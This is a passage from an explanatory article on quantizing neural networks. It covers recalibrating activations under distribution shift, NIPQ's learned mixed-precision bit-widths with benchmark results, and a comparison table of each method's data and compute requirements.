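It is cheaper to adapt the activation ranges, as dynamic ranges do, or to correct the activations themselves. The method in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* corrects them with each channel's calibration mean and spread:

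    x′ = μ_cal + (σ_cal / σ_now) · (x − μ_now)

Suppose a channel had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the calibration data, and fog changes these to 1.6 and 0.25. An activation of 1.85 is one standard deviation above the new mean, so the correction changes it to 1.5, one standard deviation above the old mean. The corrected activations then have the mean and standard deviation for which the quantization grid was chosen.

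The correction assumes that a change in a channel's mean or spread comes from the shift. If a camera records only snowploughs all day, the channels that respond to snowploughs will have a high mean because snowploughs are really there, and moving it back would remove useful information. The correction also can't restore a distinction that the fog has already erased.

### More bits for sensitive layers

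Mixed precision gives each layer its own bit-width, which can make better use of memory because some layers tolerate rounding better than others. Under the curvature formula, removing one bit from a layer doubles its step size and so quadruples the expected increase in the loss from that layer.

Suppose two layers have equally many weights and the same range, but one has 64 times the curvature of the other. If the less sensitive layer adds 1 unit to the loss at 4 bits, the two together add 65. Using 5 bits for the sensitive layer and 3 for the other takes the same memory but adds 64/4 + 1 × 4 = 20 units.

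NIPQ learns the bit-widths along with the weights. It treats each bit-width as an adjustable number between 2 and 16 and rounds it at random during training, so a value of 4.3 means 4 bits in 70% of steps and 5 bits in 30%. A second term in the loss keeps the network near a target for memory or computation, where computation is the number of multiplications times the weight bits times the activation bits. Shin and colleagues found that layers with more curvature received more bits when the target was average bit-width.

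NIPQ's gain over other methods depended on the network. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, NIPQ reached 69.47% accuracy, and LSQ with 4 bits in every layer reached 69.39% with about the same computation. For MobileNetV2, NIPQ reached 71.58% with 5.3 billion bit operations, and an earlier method with uniform 4-bit numbers reached 69.86% with the same number. Both MobileNetV2 results used distillation. On YOLOv5-S, an object detector, NIPQ's precision score at an average of 3 bits was 0.801, compared with 0.761 for LSQ and 0.857 at full precision.

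NIPQ differs from these methods in both its noise training and its mixed bit-widths, so the results do not separate the two effects. Some gaps also reflect differences in how the first and last layers were quantized. A nominally 4-bit LSQ version of MobileNetV2 needed 15.8 billion bit operations, three times as many as the other 4-bit version, probably because its first and last layers stayed at full precision.

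Mixed precision could reduce reliability. In Shin and colleagues' plots, the loss around a network with mixed bit-widths was less smooth than around one with 3 bits throughout, and they suggest that mixed precision gives up some robustness for accuracy. The method also chooses bit-widths using clean training data, and different layers may be most sensitive to rounding on foggy images.

For language models, the results for Q4_K_M on refusals and Kitty on long answers indirectly support mixed precision, since both methods store some values with more bits than others.

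### What each method needs

| Method | Data | Labels | Gradients | Extra memory in use | Tested on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Training set | Yes | Gradients of gradients | None | No |
| NIPQ, including mixed precision | Training set | Yes | One per step | None | No |
| QT-DoG | Several training domains | Yes | One per step | None | Yes |
| FQAT | Several training domains | Yes | Two per step | None | Yes |
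| Recti-Q | Sample of the training set | Yes | Adapter only | 0.10 to 0.34 MB for DeiT-S | Yes |
| Restoring channel statistics | Calibration data and inputs in use | No | None | A mean and a spread per channel | Yes |
| Dynamic ranges | None | No | None | Up to one layer's full output | Yes |

A developer who has only a finished model can use dynamic ranges or a rotation, which need no labels. Retuning the score scale of an image-text model takes a few labelled examples. Recti-Q needs more, though far fewer than full retraining. The other methods need the original training data or similar data, and make most sense for a developer who is training the network anyway.

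Most of these tests used image models with fewer than 100 million weights. The gradient penalty would take far more computation for a language model with billions of weights. *Towards Quantization-Aware Training for Ultra-Low-Bit Reasoning LLMs* (Okoshi, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing versions of quantization-aware training often harm reasoning below 4 bits. It finds that quantization affects reasoning differently from the abilities a model gains in pretraining, and proposes training in two stages, the first using calibration text from several domains.
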